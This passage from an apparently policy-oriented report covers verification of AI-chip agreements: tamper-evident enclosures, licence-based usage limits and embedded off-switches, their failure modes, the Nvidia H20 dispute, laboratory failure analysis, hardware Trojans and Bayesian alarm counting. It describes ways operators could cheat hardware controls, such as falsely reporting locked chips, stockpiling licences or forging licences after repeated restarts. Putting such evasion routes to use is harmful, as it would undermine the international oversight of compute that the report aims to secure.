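It is also doubtful that inspectors would recognise skilled tampering. Petrie and Aarne say that some Cold War seals can apparently be defeated, and they expect that states could probably compromise even the best enclosures available today. They cannot estimate the cost per device, which matters because an attack that costs $50,000 a chip is no use to someone who needs 10,000 chips. Aarne and Petrie warn that existing protections may be insufficient for high-stakes international use and may need a jointly developed replacement.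 Ansari likewise classes tamper-evident enclosures as needing more research. The more optimistic rating in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* covers a broader group of measures, including seals and cameras already on the market, which may explain much of the difference.

Accidental damage makes the inspectors' task harder still. If clumsy handling broke one seal in 200 (an illustrative figure), inspectors would find about four broken seals among 770 chips from an honest operator. Tampering with 100 chips would add less than one to that count on average, so inspectors could not tell an honest operator from a tampering one by counting broken seals. They would have to compare each broken seal with the declared repairs, the camera recordings and the chip's last signed readings. If these did not explain the damage, they would send the device to a laboratory. As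 with a GPU whose measurements do not match, the operator would have to leave the server untouched until an inspector had collected it.

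## Usage limits that trigger by mistake or fail to trigger

Attestation, logs and seals only inform the verifier, whereas a usage limit acts on the chip. If the limit goes wrong, an honest operator loses computing power or a restricted one gets more than the agreement allows. Designers can choose in advance which error to risk by making the chip fail closed, so that it stops working when the limit breaks, or fail open, so that it keeps running without a limit.

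### Licences, link caps and embedded off-switches

A licence is a signed message that permits a chip to do a set amount of work. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes a version that existing chips could receive as a firmware update. Each licence names one chip and gives a serial number and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace the chip's work. When it starts, the chip looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence, checks the signature, records the serial number to prevent reuse, and adds the allowance to a meter that counts down as the chip runs. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. Petrie's sample licence allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles, which would last about a week at an assumed 1.7 billion cycles a second.

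The chip stops when its permission runs out, so nobody has to send it a command. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable kind of remote off-switch, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block a command to stop. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering licences over a network or on physical media, which would also suit data centres without an internet connection.

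A link cap, such as RAND's fixed set, limits fast communication to a preauthorised group of chips. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a US Commerce Department request for comment, would keep traffic outside the group below 1 gigabyte per second. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes limits that the exporter could update as training methods change.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes moving the check from firmware into the security blocks mentioned earlier, small circuits that each control an essential function such as adding numbers or routing data. Each circuit generates a random number and sends it, usually through the chip's owner, to whoever issues the licences. The issuer replies with a licence that is valid only for that number and adds to the circuit's allowance. The allowance resets to zero whenever the chip powers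 on. Petrie estimates that 10,000 such circuits would occupy about 0.5% of an H100. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the logic beside them.

### What each failure looks like

| What breaks | Fail-closed result | Fail-open result |
|---|---|---|
| Licence server | Many chips stop as their licences run out | Chips keep working without renewal |
| Clock or meter | One chip stops early | One chip works for longer than its licence allows |
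| One security circuit | One chip stops or miscalculates | Nothing visible, because the other circuits still lock |
| Link cap | A replacement chip cannot join its group | The group grows beyond its limit |

When a limit stops a chip by mistake (a fail-closed error), the operator notices at once and has every reason to report it. The verifier sees the chip stop reporting, much as it would if the chip had died or been smuggled away. The timing and the number of chips affected help to tell these cases apart. A server failure should affect every operator that uses the server, while a faulty meter affects one chip. A meter that runs 1% fast would end a 30-day licence about seven hours early.

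Some stops result from precautions against tampering. Petrie's 2024 design compares several meters and discards the remaining allowance if they disagree, so an accidental clock fault would also erase it. A new licence restores the allowance, so this response is much milder than an enclosure that destroys the chip. Petrie and colleagues also describe chips that restrict themselves if they cannot confirm that they are near a trusted landmark. Replies from the landmark can be slow for reasons other than distance, so a damaged cable could lock chips that had never moved.

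Petrie and Aarne suggest that regulators could require evidence that a chip's earlier use complied with the rules before issuing each new licence. Any innocent fault in a usage log could then also stop the chip. The parties would have to decide whether a chip keeps its licence while they investigate a gap in its log.

With licences, the operator also has to judge whether the verifier is acting in good faith. If no licence arrives, the verifier's server may have broken, or the verifier may be withholding the licence to hold back a competitor, and the unanswered request doesn't show which. A rival state gains from a stoppage, and so does a saboteur who wants the operator to abandon the agreement.

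An operator can gain by falsely reporting that chips have locked. If it has found a way around the usage limit on 1,000 chips, it can report them as locked and use them in secret, because the verifier will not expect any logs from them. The verifier should therefore ask for locked chips to be disconnected and collected, or at least check their power use.

A fail-open error produces no alarm because the chip keeps working. The verifier can find it by comparing the licences it has issued with the work the chip has done. A chip on daily licences that drew full power for 30 days should have used 30 licences. If it used ten, it worked without permission for 20 days. The operator has gained computing power and can claim that the meter was broken.

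That excuse is more believable for the firmware version, where a fault in one meter or one check could lift the limit on the whole chip. In the embedded version, thousands of circuits would have to fail in the same direction, which random faults would practically never cause. The remaining explanations are a flaw that all the circuits share, a leaked licensing key and deliberate interference. The verifier can look for a shared flaw by withholding licences from a few chips of the same design and checking whether they stop.

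The more serious cases of limits failing to trigger are likely to be deliberate. Baker and colleagues consider the hardware security problems of locked chips severe and unsolved. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could secretly learn to unlock many of its own chips while its rivals' chips remain restricted. If changing the rules required every party's signature, that state could also block a fix.

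Repairs complicate link caps. A fleet of 100,000 chips would need about 450 replacements a year at the rate cited earlier, and each new chip would need authorisation to join its group. An honest operator will want this quickly, but a cheater could report working chips as broken and keep both the old and new ones, so the verifier should withdraw the old chip's authorisation before adding its replacement. A cap can also work as designed and still fail to achieve its purpose. Ansari reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

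### A worked example of wrong stops

The numbers in this example are assumptions, since nobody has measured how often such circuits fail. Suppose that each chip has 10,000 security circuits, that each circuit has a one-in-100-million chance of locking wrongly in any month, and that a single lock stops the chip. The chance that a given chip stops in a month is then:

10,000 × 10<sup>−8</sup> = 10<sup>−4</sup>, or one in 10,000

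In a fleet of 100,000 chips, about ten would stop by mistake each month. A training job that uses 10,000 chips at once would stop about once a month, because the whole job waits for the missing chip.

That would be a small burden, since the same fleet would already have roughly 400 to 2,500 ordinary failures a month, by the earlier estimates for usage logs. But the result depends heavily on the assumed rate. If each circuit instead locked by mistake once in a million months, 1,000 chips would stop each month and the job would halt about 100 times. Petrie concedes that flawed circuits could block legitimate use, but expects the methods chipmakers use for other circuit blocks to control the risk.

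Manufacturers could check the lower rate before deployment. By the usual rule of thumb, running 2,500 chips for a year (30,000 chip-months) without a wrong stop would support a rate of one in 10,000 chips a month. Manufacturers would learn little from such a trial about faults that affect many chips at once, such as a bug in the software that passes licences to the circuits. CNAS notes that some chip firms already sell operating licences that let them deactivate certain features remotely. Those firms' records of accidental deactivation would be a useful starting point for estimating how often such faults occur.

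### Grace periods, spare licences and redundancy

Suppose that, of the ten wrong stops a month, eight happen because a licence was damaged on its way to a circuit and two because a circuit has permanently broken. A grace period lets the chip run for a set time after its licence lapses, so that the operator can fetch another. Spare licences stored beside the chip let it replace a damaged one immediately. Neither helps with a broken circuit, but guarding each function with two circuits does, if the function stops only when both lock.

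| Measure | Wrong stops a month among 100,000 chips | What a cheater gains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Nothing |
| Three-day grace period | 2 | Three days of unlicensed use, up to 2.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Six spare daily licences | 2 | Six days of use after the verifier stops issuing licences, up to 5.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| Paired circuits | Practically none | 5,000 circuits to defeat on each chip instead of 10,000 |

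The FLOP figures are for 100,000 chips all running at full speed, 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second each. At that speed the fleet would reach the EU's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about 28 hours, while a cluster of 10,000 chips would need nearly 12 days. A grace period that is harmless for a small operator may therefore be long enough for a large one to train a model the agreement prohibits.

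A cheater can use the whole cushion at once:

time to stop = remaining allowance + spare licences + grace period

The verifier should limit this total, not each part separately. It could also deduct any grace time from the next licence, so that an operator cannot gain extra days by repeatedly letting licences lapse. Petrie (2024) warns that owners could stockpile licences, and suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that a chip has used its old licences before issuing more.

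Redundancy looks like the best trade-off in this example, because it removes the broken circuits as a cause and still leaves an attacker with 5,000 circuits to defeat. It would also solve the problem of damaged licences if each circuit received its own licence. The calculation assumes that circuits fail independently, but a voltage dip could affect two neighbours, so designers should place paired circuits well apart. Redundancy also doesn't help if the licence server goes down, since every circuit's licence then runs out at the same time.

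Spare licences are less useful in the embedded design than in the firmware one. Nobody can issue a licence for a random number that a circuit has not yet generated, and the allowance disappears when the power goes off. After a power cut, every chip in the data centre would need new licences before it could work. If the connection to the licence server was also down, the chips would all stay locked.

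Petrie sketches an optional circuit that counts licences in permanent memory instead of using random numbers, so an issuer could prepare spares in advance. Each licence uses up one bit, and Petrie allows 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. That leaves 175 bits for restarts, or about three a month. A chip in a building where restarts are more frequent could run out of bits and lock permanently.

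Another type of circuit uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and each licence has to reveal 50 of them. Petrie assumes about 100 licences in five years, which would reveal at most half the secret. But if an operator restarted its chips every day and received a new licence each time, it would see about 84% of the secret within a year. It could then forge a licence by guessing only about eight bits, which would take minutes. These circuits would supplement the main ones, so they could not unlock the chip on their own. Still, the verifier should count restarts and ask for an explanation when there are too many.

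### The objection that a usage limit is a weapon

Nvidia opposes any mechanism that can disable its chips remotely. It set out its reasons in August 2025, after a Chinese regulator summoned it over alleged security risks in its chips, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". Anyone who took over such a control could shut down every chip subject to it, and Nvidia points out that its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and supercomputers.

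Nvidia cites the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993 with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws that could have let others tamper with it, and the chip's existence undermined users' confidence. Nvidia also compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

Nvidia has a commercial reason to object to kill switches, because it sells chips to countries that would not buy them with an American off-switch. Industry statements about feasibility also call for some caution. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Congressman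 Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the act, said Nvidia representatives had told him, though never in writing, that they could track chips. However, tracking a chip is much less drastic than disabling it, and Nvidia's case against kill switches does not depend on whether they are feasible.

Part of Nvidia's argument is about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent. The licensing proposals are public, and an operator under an agreement would know about the limit. Aarne and Petrie would also restrict licensing mechanisms to specialised AI chips. But a mechanism that users know about can still have a single point of failure, and Petrie includes this danger in his list of attacks. Anyone who destroyed all copies of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips, and anyone who stole the keys could unlock them. He recommends keeping backups in several places and using different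 keys for different batches of chips.

Locally held licences partly address the objection. If an attacker brings down the server, chips with a week's supply keep working for a week, and the operator can get new licences by satellite link or on a storage device. There is no shutdown command to send, so an attacker cannot immediately switch off a chip, and the verifier cannot immediately stop a dangerous training run.

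Another answer is to divide the power to issue licences among several states. If a licence needs signatures from *k* of *n* states, then *k* stolen keys are enough to forge one, and *n* − *k* + 1 refusals are enough to stop a chip. Aarne and Petrie propose accepting a licence from any one of a set of major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. This protects operators well, but it lets each state license its own chips whatever the others think. The 2024 firmware paper mentions requiring signatures from two-thirds of the regulators. With six states, a licence would need four signatures, and three refusals would block it.

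If the United States and China are the only signatories, requiring one signature lets each country exempt itself, while requiring both lets each shut down the other's data centres by not signing. Adding a neutral third signatory and requiring any two signatures would solve this, provided that both countries trusted the third. Ansari notes that no prototype of shared control exists, and that nobody has settled what should happen when a signatory does not respond. An agreement would need a deadline after which the remaining signatures suffice, but a cheater could then benefit from cutting off a signatory that was about to refuse.

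Slowing a chip is less drastic than stopping it. In the RAND scheme, chips with expired licences keep 1% of their performance. The fleet of 100,000 would then work like 1,000 unrestricted chips and need about 116 days to reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which would give the parties time to find the fault. A slowed chip could also keep signing reports about its meter and last licence, whereas investigators could examine only the hardware of a stopped chip. An agreement could reduce performance gradually, for instance to half speed after a day and 1% after a week, but this would let a cheater compute more.

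Petrie and colleagues also propose a baseline of activities that no authority could switch off, such as work on small clusters or with models already approved as safe. A hospital's diagnostic system could then keep running during a dispute between governments. But nobody could reliably correct a mistake in the baseline, because owners would not need to install the update. If a model approved as safe later proved dangerous, every chip could still run it.

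Parties that only want to verify each other's conduct can avoid the objection by leaving usage limits out. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one with enforced limits. If one side broke a verification agreement, the other could respond at once with chips that had never been locked. Under enforced limits, the cheater might have spent years learning to unlock its chips before the honest side began to unlock its own.

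## Finding the cause: defects, sabotage and laboratory examination

When a chip fails its attestation, loses part of its log, has a broken seal or locks by mistake, the parties need to know who or what was responsible, since it may not be the operator.

| Who or what caused the signal | Likely motive | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The operator | To hide work that the agreement forbids | Faults follow one site, project or work shift |
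| The manufacturer, by accident | None | Faults follow a production lot or firmware version at every operator |
| The manufacturer or its government, on purpose | To spy on, slow down or discredit a rival | Faults follow a lot or version but occur only in the rival's data centres |
| The verifier | To make the operator open its records | Faults begin after an inspection, or in equipment that the verifier supplied |
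| A third party | To make the agreement fail | Signs of a break-in at a site whose operator had nothing to gain |

A capable saboteur could imitate any of these patterns, so they only tell investigators where to look first.

### The dispute over Nvidia's H20

The list becomes politically awkward when one party's companies design the chips that the other party runs. If an agreement between the United States and China covered Nvidia GPUs in Chinese data centres, Nvidia would be subject to the laws of the United States, the verifying state. After a failure, Washington would suspect the Chinese operator, while Beijing would suspect Nvidia, the US government or both. Nvidia would also hold most of the information that could identify the cause, such as the design files, factory test records and diagnostic software.

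China has already voiced this suspicion without a failed check to prompt it. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over the H20, a less powerful GPU developed to comply with US restrictions on exports to China. The US government had allowed sales to resume about two weeks earlier. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) reports that the regulator wanted an explanation and "relevant proof materials". The regulator said US experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature. *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops* (Tang, 2025) adds that the regulator did not name the experts, and that it referred to US lawmakers who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. In both reports, the accusation relied on what Americans had said and not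 on tests of an H20.

Nvidia replied that its chips have no "backdoors" that would let anyone access or control them remotely. The following week it published its case against kill switches in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*. By 12 August, Chinese authorities had still sent notices discouraging a range of firms from using the H20, especially for government or national-security work, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025).

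Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* notes that a delay-based location check doesn't need a kill switch or a backdoor, and that the Chip Security Act doesn't require either. But the bill still appears to have fuelled Chinese concerns. A state that proposes to monitor a rival's chips therefore gives the rival a reason to distrust the chips it has already bought.

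Neither side could easily have proved its case. Nvidia could not show that something was absent from a chip with tens of billions of transistors, and a statement about the H20 as sold would not cover firmware that Nvidia might sign later. The regulator could cite a technical possibility, but it needed to find an actual hidden function to show that Nvidia had used it. If H20s had started to fail in Chinese data centres that autumn, each government would already have had an explanation that blamed the other. In its post, Nvidia recommends "independent validation" of products, which would probably persuade Beijing more than a denial, but only if the validators had access to the design and Beijing had a say in choosing them.

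### Faults that follow a lot or a version

Supply-chain defects cluster by lot number, production date or firmware version. A chip factory processes silicon wafers in lots, usually of up to 25 wafers, or about 1,500 chips at most for a chip as large as the H100. If a machine was out of adjustment while processing a lot, the fault may affect many chips in that lot and hardly any outside it. A faulty firmware release affects the devices that run it, wherever they are. An operator who interferes with chips chooses them for other reasons, such as the job they are running, so the affected chips will probably come from many lots and share a room or a project.

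A storage fault from 2019 illustrates the difference. That November, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) warned customers that a firmware fault would make some of its server solid-state drives fail permanently and lose their data after 32,768 hours of operation (three years, 270 days and eight hours). A signed 16-bit counter can hold at most 32,767, so a counter of operating hours had probably overflowed. HPE had learned of the fault from the drives' manufacturer, and it released corrected firmware. It also warned that drives put into service together would probably fail at almost the same time.

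Suppose an operator had stored its usage logs on such drives and installed them all on the same day. Nearly four years later, it would have lost most of its records within hours, including the second copy if that was on drives of the same age. A verifier who looked only at this site would suspect the operator of destroying evidence. The drives' operating hours would be the operator's best defence. If drives of the same model had failed at exactly 32,768 hours at other companies, on different dates, the operator would probably not be to blame. If drives with the corrected firmware had survived past that point, the firmware would be the cause.

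The same evidence would not rule out sabotage by the manufacturer. A programmer who wanted the drives to fail on a schedule could plant a timer and disguise it as an ordinary overflow. Investigators could read the source code and ask who wrote the line, when and why, but a careful saboteur would have prepared an innocent answer to each question. A fault shared across a lot or version is, however, good evidence that operators did not cause it. If chips from one lot develop the same fault in American and Chinese data centres, neither country's operators are likely to have caused it, because neither can reach the other's chips.

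This reasoning fails if one operator bought the whole lot, which is common when customers order thousands of chips at a time. The chips then share a lot, a site and an operator, so investigators cannot tell which of these matters. Aarne and Petrie propose that each customer receive as random a collection of devices as possible, so that a state that had compromised one batch could not then buy it up. Random allocation would also help with attribution, because it would spread each lot across many sites and give each site chips from many lots.

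### Preserving the device and tracing its custody

An investigation should begin with the steps that change nothing and end with those that destroy the device. Before anyone moves the chip from its place in the data centre, someone should photograph the server, its cables and its seals. The operator should then copy the server's logs and give the verifier a hash of the copy, so that neither side can alter the record later without the other noticing.

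The parties have to decide in advance when to cut the power. A GPU's main memory loses its contents when the power goes off, but software on a running server can overwrite evidence. A reasonable compromise would be to disconnect the network, request a final signed report from the chip, and then switch the server off. The signed report deserves more weight than the server's logs.

Cold or an empty battery during transport to the laboratory could make an enclosure erase a key that had survived the original incident. The battery therefore needs checking before departure, and the crate needs a temperature recorder, as it would for a new delivery.

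Investigators also have to reconstruct who has had the chip since it left the factory. Engineers in treaty verification classify equipment by who supplied it. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Brotz treats the last party that had sole control of a device as its supplier. If the host of an inspection buys a commercial device and has it ready when the inspectors arrive, the device counts as the host's, whoever made it. By this rule, a GPU that spent three months in an operator's warehouse would count as the operator's, even if it arrived in Nvidia's original packaging.

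The rule helps identify whom to examine most closely, but it doesn't prove guilt, because an earlier holder could have planted something that stayed dormant. The custody record should cover the foundry, the packaging plant, the server assembler, the freight company and the operator, and note which of them held the device alone and for how long. Custody also matters during the investigation. If the verifier takes a chip away alone and finds a drill hole in the enclosure, the operator will claim that the verifier drilled it. Representatives of both sides should travel with the device, or each side should put its own seal on the crate.

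### Comparing chips and reproducing the fault

Brotz distinguishes exact comparisons from functional ones. In an exact comparison, the examiner checks a copy against a trusted original, as attestation does with firmware. In a functional comparison, the examiner checks whether two things that may differ in form do the same job and nothing more. Exact comparisons can have very small uncertainties, but functional ones usually leave some doubt even when the result is a match. Chips cannot be compared exactly because no two pieces of silicon are identical atom for atom, so examiners have to decide which differences matter.

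The choice of reference chips is just as important. Investigators would normally use chips from the same lot, preferably some that the operator has never held. The parties could set aside ten chips from each lot at delivery and store them under both sides' seals. For a lot of 1,500, that would take 0.7% of the chips out of use. However, if somebody had altered the whole lot at the factory, the reference chips would contain the same alteration, and only a comparison with the design or with chips from an independent source could reveal it.

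Next, investigators try to reproduce the fault by running the suspect chip and several reference chips through the original workload at the temperature and voltage in the server's records.

| Result | Most likely explanations | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The suspect chip and the reference chips all fail | A defect in the design, lot or software | A flaw that the manufacturer planted |
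| Only the suspect chip fails | An individual defect, wear or damage | Damage that somebody caused deliberately |
| No chip fails | A temporary fault, or a cause outside the chip | Interference that ended before the investigation began |

Investigators will often fail to reproduce the reported fault, a result so common in the repair industry that it has a name, "no fault found". As with silent data corruption, this doesn't show that the operator invented the fault. If investigators then raise the temperature and voltage until something breaks, they should do so only on reference chips, because extreme conditions can cause new damage that nobody could afterwards distinguish from the old.

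### Looking inside the package

If these tests do not explain the fault, the laboratory examines the package, the housing that holds the chip and connects it to the circuit board. X-ray images can show cracked or missing solder joints, drill holes, and components that are not in the design. High doses of X-rays can change the contents of some memory chips, so the laboratory should read out the firmware first. An acoustic microscope reveals layers that have separated, because ultrasound reflects strongly from the air gaps between them. The sample usually has to be placed in water, which could wash off chemical residues left if someone opened the package earlier. The laboratory should look for these residues before using the microscope.

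Opening the package is irreversible. Technicians remove the housing with acid, a laser or a saw, then examine the chip with optical and electron microscopes. On the H100, as on most large processors, the transistors and wiring face down into the package, so technicians looking from above see the bare back of the silicon and have to thin it, grind it away or look through it with infrared light. Practising on a reference chip first is sensible, and would also show which scratches and stains come from the laboratory's procedure.

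Failure analysis is an established field and can often determine what physically happened to a device. Electrical overstress, meaning more voltage or current than a part can withstand, leaves melted metal and burnt insulation. A large melted area suggests a surge from the power supply, whereas static electricity from a technician's hand usually leaves a much smaller mark. Solder fatigue results from repeated heating and cooling, which makes the chip, package and board expand and contract by different amounts. Over time the solder joints between them crack, usually starting near the corners, where the movement is greatest. Opening and resealing a device may leave adhesive of a different composition, solder that has melted twice or tool marks.

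Each of these findings can also have a deliberate cause.

| Finding | Innocent cause | Deliberate cause |
|---|---|---|
| Melted metal | A power surge or faulty power supply | Somebody applied too much voltage |
| Fatigue cracks in the solder | Years of changing workloads | The operator repeatedly heated and cooled the chip to wear it out |
| Foreign adhesive or twice-melted solder | An undeclared but honest repair | Somebody opened the device to reach the chip |
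| No visible damage | A temporary fault or a software bug | Somebody briefly disturbed the supply voltage, or loaded and then removed altered software |

Melted metal is harder to interpret if the enclosure uses a capacitor to burn out the chip, because the damage might be a result of the alarm rather than its cause. The laboratory could trigger the mechanism in a few reference devices to see what damage it causes.

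Physical evidence is most useful for testing a specific story. If an operator blames wear, the number of heating cycles in the chip's signed records should roughly match the condition of its solder. If the records show 200 cycles but the joints look as if they had been through 5,000, that would suggest that the records are incomplete or that somebody wore the chip out on purpose. A match makes the operator's account more believable, but laboratory examination still can't show whether somebody scheduled those workloads to break the chip. Establishing motive would take other evidence, such as messages, witness interviews or the timing of the failure.

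### Why no laboratory can rule out a hidden circuit

A hardware Trojan is a malicious circuit added to a chip before delivery. It might suppress log entries or stop the chip on a certain date, and could stay inactive throughout every test. The most direct way to look for one is to take the chip apart. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes how technicians polish or etch away one layer at a time, photograph each with an electron or ion microscope, and compare the images with those of a trusted "golden" chip. The method is practical only for small numbers of chips. The paper cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, which connects the transistors to the wiring above, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

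Some alterations are also very hard to see. A transistor's behaviour depends on small amounts of other elements in the silicon, and a manufacturer can change these amounts without changing the shape of any part of the chip. According to *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026), special imaging methods can reveal such differences, but applying them uniformly to a whole chip would be costly and difficult.

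Even a perfect examination covers only the chips the laboratory destroys. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a foundry that alters only a small part of a batch, so opening a few chips does not clear the rest. If five chips in a batch of 100 were altered and the laboratory opened three, it would miss all five about 86% of the time. Aarne and Petrie propose testing one device in 1,000, including taking detailed images of the chip. They calculate that a manufacturer that slipped in 1,000 compromised devices would have a 63% chance of being caught. For 100 devices, the same formula gives about 10%, and it assumes that the examiners would recognise the alteration. Aarne and Petrie also propose precautions that make it harder to plant a circuit, such as independently testing every guarantee processor and keeping inspectors permanently in the factories.

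Researchers in nuclear verification have worked on this problem for much longer, and they have no accepted method of proving that an electronic system is free of vulnerabilities. Their standard example is the information barrier, a device that would measure the radiation from a warhead and display only whether the warhead is genuine. The host state has to be sure that the device leaks no design secrets, and the inspectors have to be sure that the host has not hidden a switch in it that produces a false pass. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reports that no viable and widely accepted system had emerged after almost thirty years of research, and that developers had found it hard to show that a device had no hidden switches. In Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), Glaser explains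 that a state that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can make the machine show a green light whenever it wants.

Kütt and Glaser's solution was to use very old electronics. They built a prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with 4,237 transistors, inside an Apple IIe computer. Enthusiasts have photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its complete circuit, so either party can check it. The processor is also too weak to hide much, and its designers could not have planned to cheat an inspection device that did not yet exist. More recently, Philippe and d'Errico (2020), in *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, warn that an adversary can manipulate hardware below the level of the transistor, and propose passive sensors that need no trusted electronics. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026)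 predicts that a purely analogue system would be much easier to authenticate.

Neither of Kütt and Glaser's arguments applies to AI chips. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, some 19 million times as many as the 6502, and future chips will come from manufacturers who know that an agreement might rely on the chips. Kütt and Glaser's approach is more promising for small devices around the chip, such as an electronic seal or a temperature recorder. A laboratory examining an AI chip can report that it found no hidden circuit in the parts it examined, but it cannot report that the chip has none. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers as a severe security challenge for mechanisms built into chips, and automated checking of a scanned layout against its design as a problem that researchers still need to solve.

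### Trade secrets, destroyed samples and shared laboratories

An operator that hands over a server may expose models, customer data or logs on its disks that have nothing to do with the fault. It could remove or encrypt the disks if the investigation concerns only the GPU. The manufacturer has more to lose, because layer-by-layer images of a chip would also help a competitor copy it. Nvidia is not a party to the agreement and is unlikely to volunteer such images to a laboratory with Chinese staff. US export controls might also prohibit it from doing so.

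Laboratory examination can also expose secrets about the protections themselves. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, summarises Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's argument that arms control is rare because the access that assures a state of its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses that the state could exploit in a later crisis. A laboratory that learns to open an enclosure without setting off the alarm would know how to tamper with every other enclosure of that design. The parties may therefore prefer to have the enclosure's designers open it while the other side watches.

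A machine could limit disclosure by comparing the images and displaying only whether they match, like an information barrier. But both sides would need to trust the machine, and an electron microscope with image-matching software is far more complex than any of the devices that nuclear researchers have failed to agree on. Human examiners working under a confidentiality agreement may be more realistic, though a government can order its citizens to break the agreement.

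Destructive tests make disagreements hard to resolve, because nobody can re-examine a solder joint once technicians have ground through it. Both sides should agree on each destructive step in advance, attend it and receive the full set of images. Where possible, the laboratory should leave part of the suspect area intact when it cuts the device.

The parties could run a joint laboratory with staff from both sides, or use one in a third country. Manufacturers may find a third country more acceptable, but few countries can take apart a leading-edge chip, and several of those are US allies. Alternatively, the parties could do without a shared institution. Each side's own laboratory would examine reference chips from the same lot, and the two laboratories would examine the suspect chip together. Before comparing findings, each side would give the other a hash of its report, so that neither could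 adjust its conclusions after seeing the other's.

Whichever laboratory they choose, the parties need to know how often it is wrong. Brotz suggests that two organisations test inspection methods together, with one preparing the samples and the other examining them blind. For AI chips, one side could prepare some that it had tampered with, some with natural defects and some undamaged, and the laboratory would have to sort them. If it examined 60 chips that had not been tampered with and reported tampering in none of them, the parties could be fairly confident that its false-accusation rate was below 5%. To show that it also missed fewer than 5% of tampered chips, it would have to examine another 60 that had been tampered with and identify them all.

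Such trials would be expensive, and no agreement on AI chips has yet funded any. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023), which draws lessons for AI from three types of nuclear agreement, lists secure, affordable and privacy-preserving ways to inspect hardware among the preparations states still need to make. The trials could start without an agreement, since a laboratory needs only chips, a partner to tamper with some of them, and the manufacturer's permission to publish the error rates.

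## Weighing alarms across a fleet of chips

Laboratories cannot take apart every chip that raises an alarm, and they will find no cause in some of the chips they do examine. The verifier can still check whether the whole fleet produces more alarms than malfunctions alone would cause. The usefulness of this comparison depends on how well the verifier knows the base rate, the frequency of alarms when nobody has tampered with the chips.

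All the inputs in the following example are assumptions:

- The operator has 100,000 monitored chips.
- A chip that nobody has touched has a 0.1% chance of raising an alarm in any month.
- There is a 1% chance that the operator has interfered with 50 chips.
- An altered chip has a 90% chance of raising an alarm in any month.

The assumed base rate is optimistic, since ordinary breakdowns alone could number 400 to 2,500 a month in such a fleet.

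### What one alarm shows

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a cause once new evidence has arrived. Take the probability of the cause before the evidence and multiply it by the chance that this cause would produce the evidence. Then divide by the total chance of seeing the evidence, whatever the cause. With *T* for a tampered chip, *N* for an untouched one and *A* for an alarm, the rule is:

P(*T* | *A*) = P(*A* | *T*) × P(*T*) / [P(*A* | *T*) × P(*T*) + P(*A* | *N*) × P(*N*)]

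The vertical bar means "given". Before any alarm, the chance that a particular chip is one of the altered ones is 1% × 50/100,000, or one in 200,000. After an alarm, it is:

(0.9 × 0.000005) / (0.9 × 0.000005 + 0.001 × 0.999995) ≈ 0.0045

The chip therefore has about a 0.45% chance of having been tampered with. If 100 operators have 100,000 chips each and one of them has altered 50 chips, then in a month the altered chips raise 45 alarms and the untouched ones raise about 10,000, so nearly all the alarms are false.

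In this example, a chip that raises an alarm has less than a 0.5% chance of having been tampered with, even though only 0.1% of honest chips raise one. Inferring a 99.9% chance from that 0.1% rate overstates the probability more than 200 times. Detecting every tampered chip would raise the probability only to 0.5%, whereas cutting the alarm rate among honest chips to 0.01% would raise it to 4.3%.

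### Counting a month's alarms

A fleet with no tampering would produce 100 alarms a month on average. If faults are independent, meaning that one chip's failure doesn't make another's more likely, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average, or 10. The fleet would then produce between 90 and 110 alarms in about two-thirds of months. If the operator had altered 50 chips, the verifier should expect 145 alarms, which is 4.5 standard deviations above the average without tampering.

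Suppose the parties set a threshold of 130 alarms a month. A fleet with no altered chips would reach it by chance in about 0.2% of months, or about once every 40 years, while a fleet with 50 altered chips would reach it in about 94% of months. By Bayes' rule, a month with 130 or more alarms raises the probability of interference from 1% to about 80%.

The total number of alarms is much stronger evidence that the operator cheated than any single alarm is that a particular chip was tampered with. Even if the operator cheated, about 100 of the 145 alarms would still come from untouched chips.

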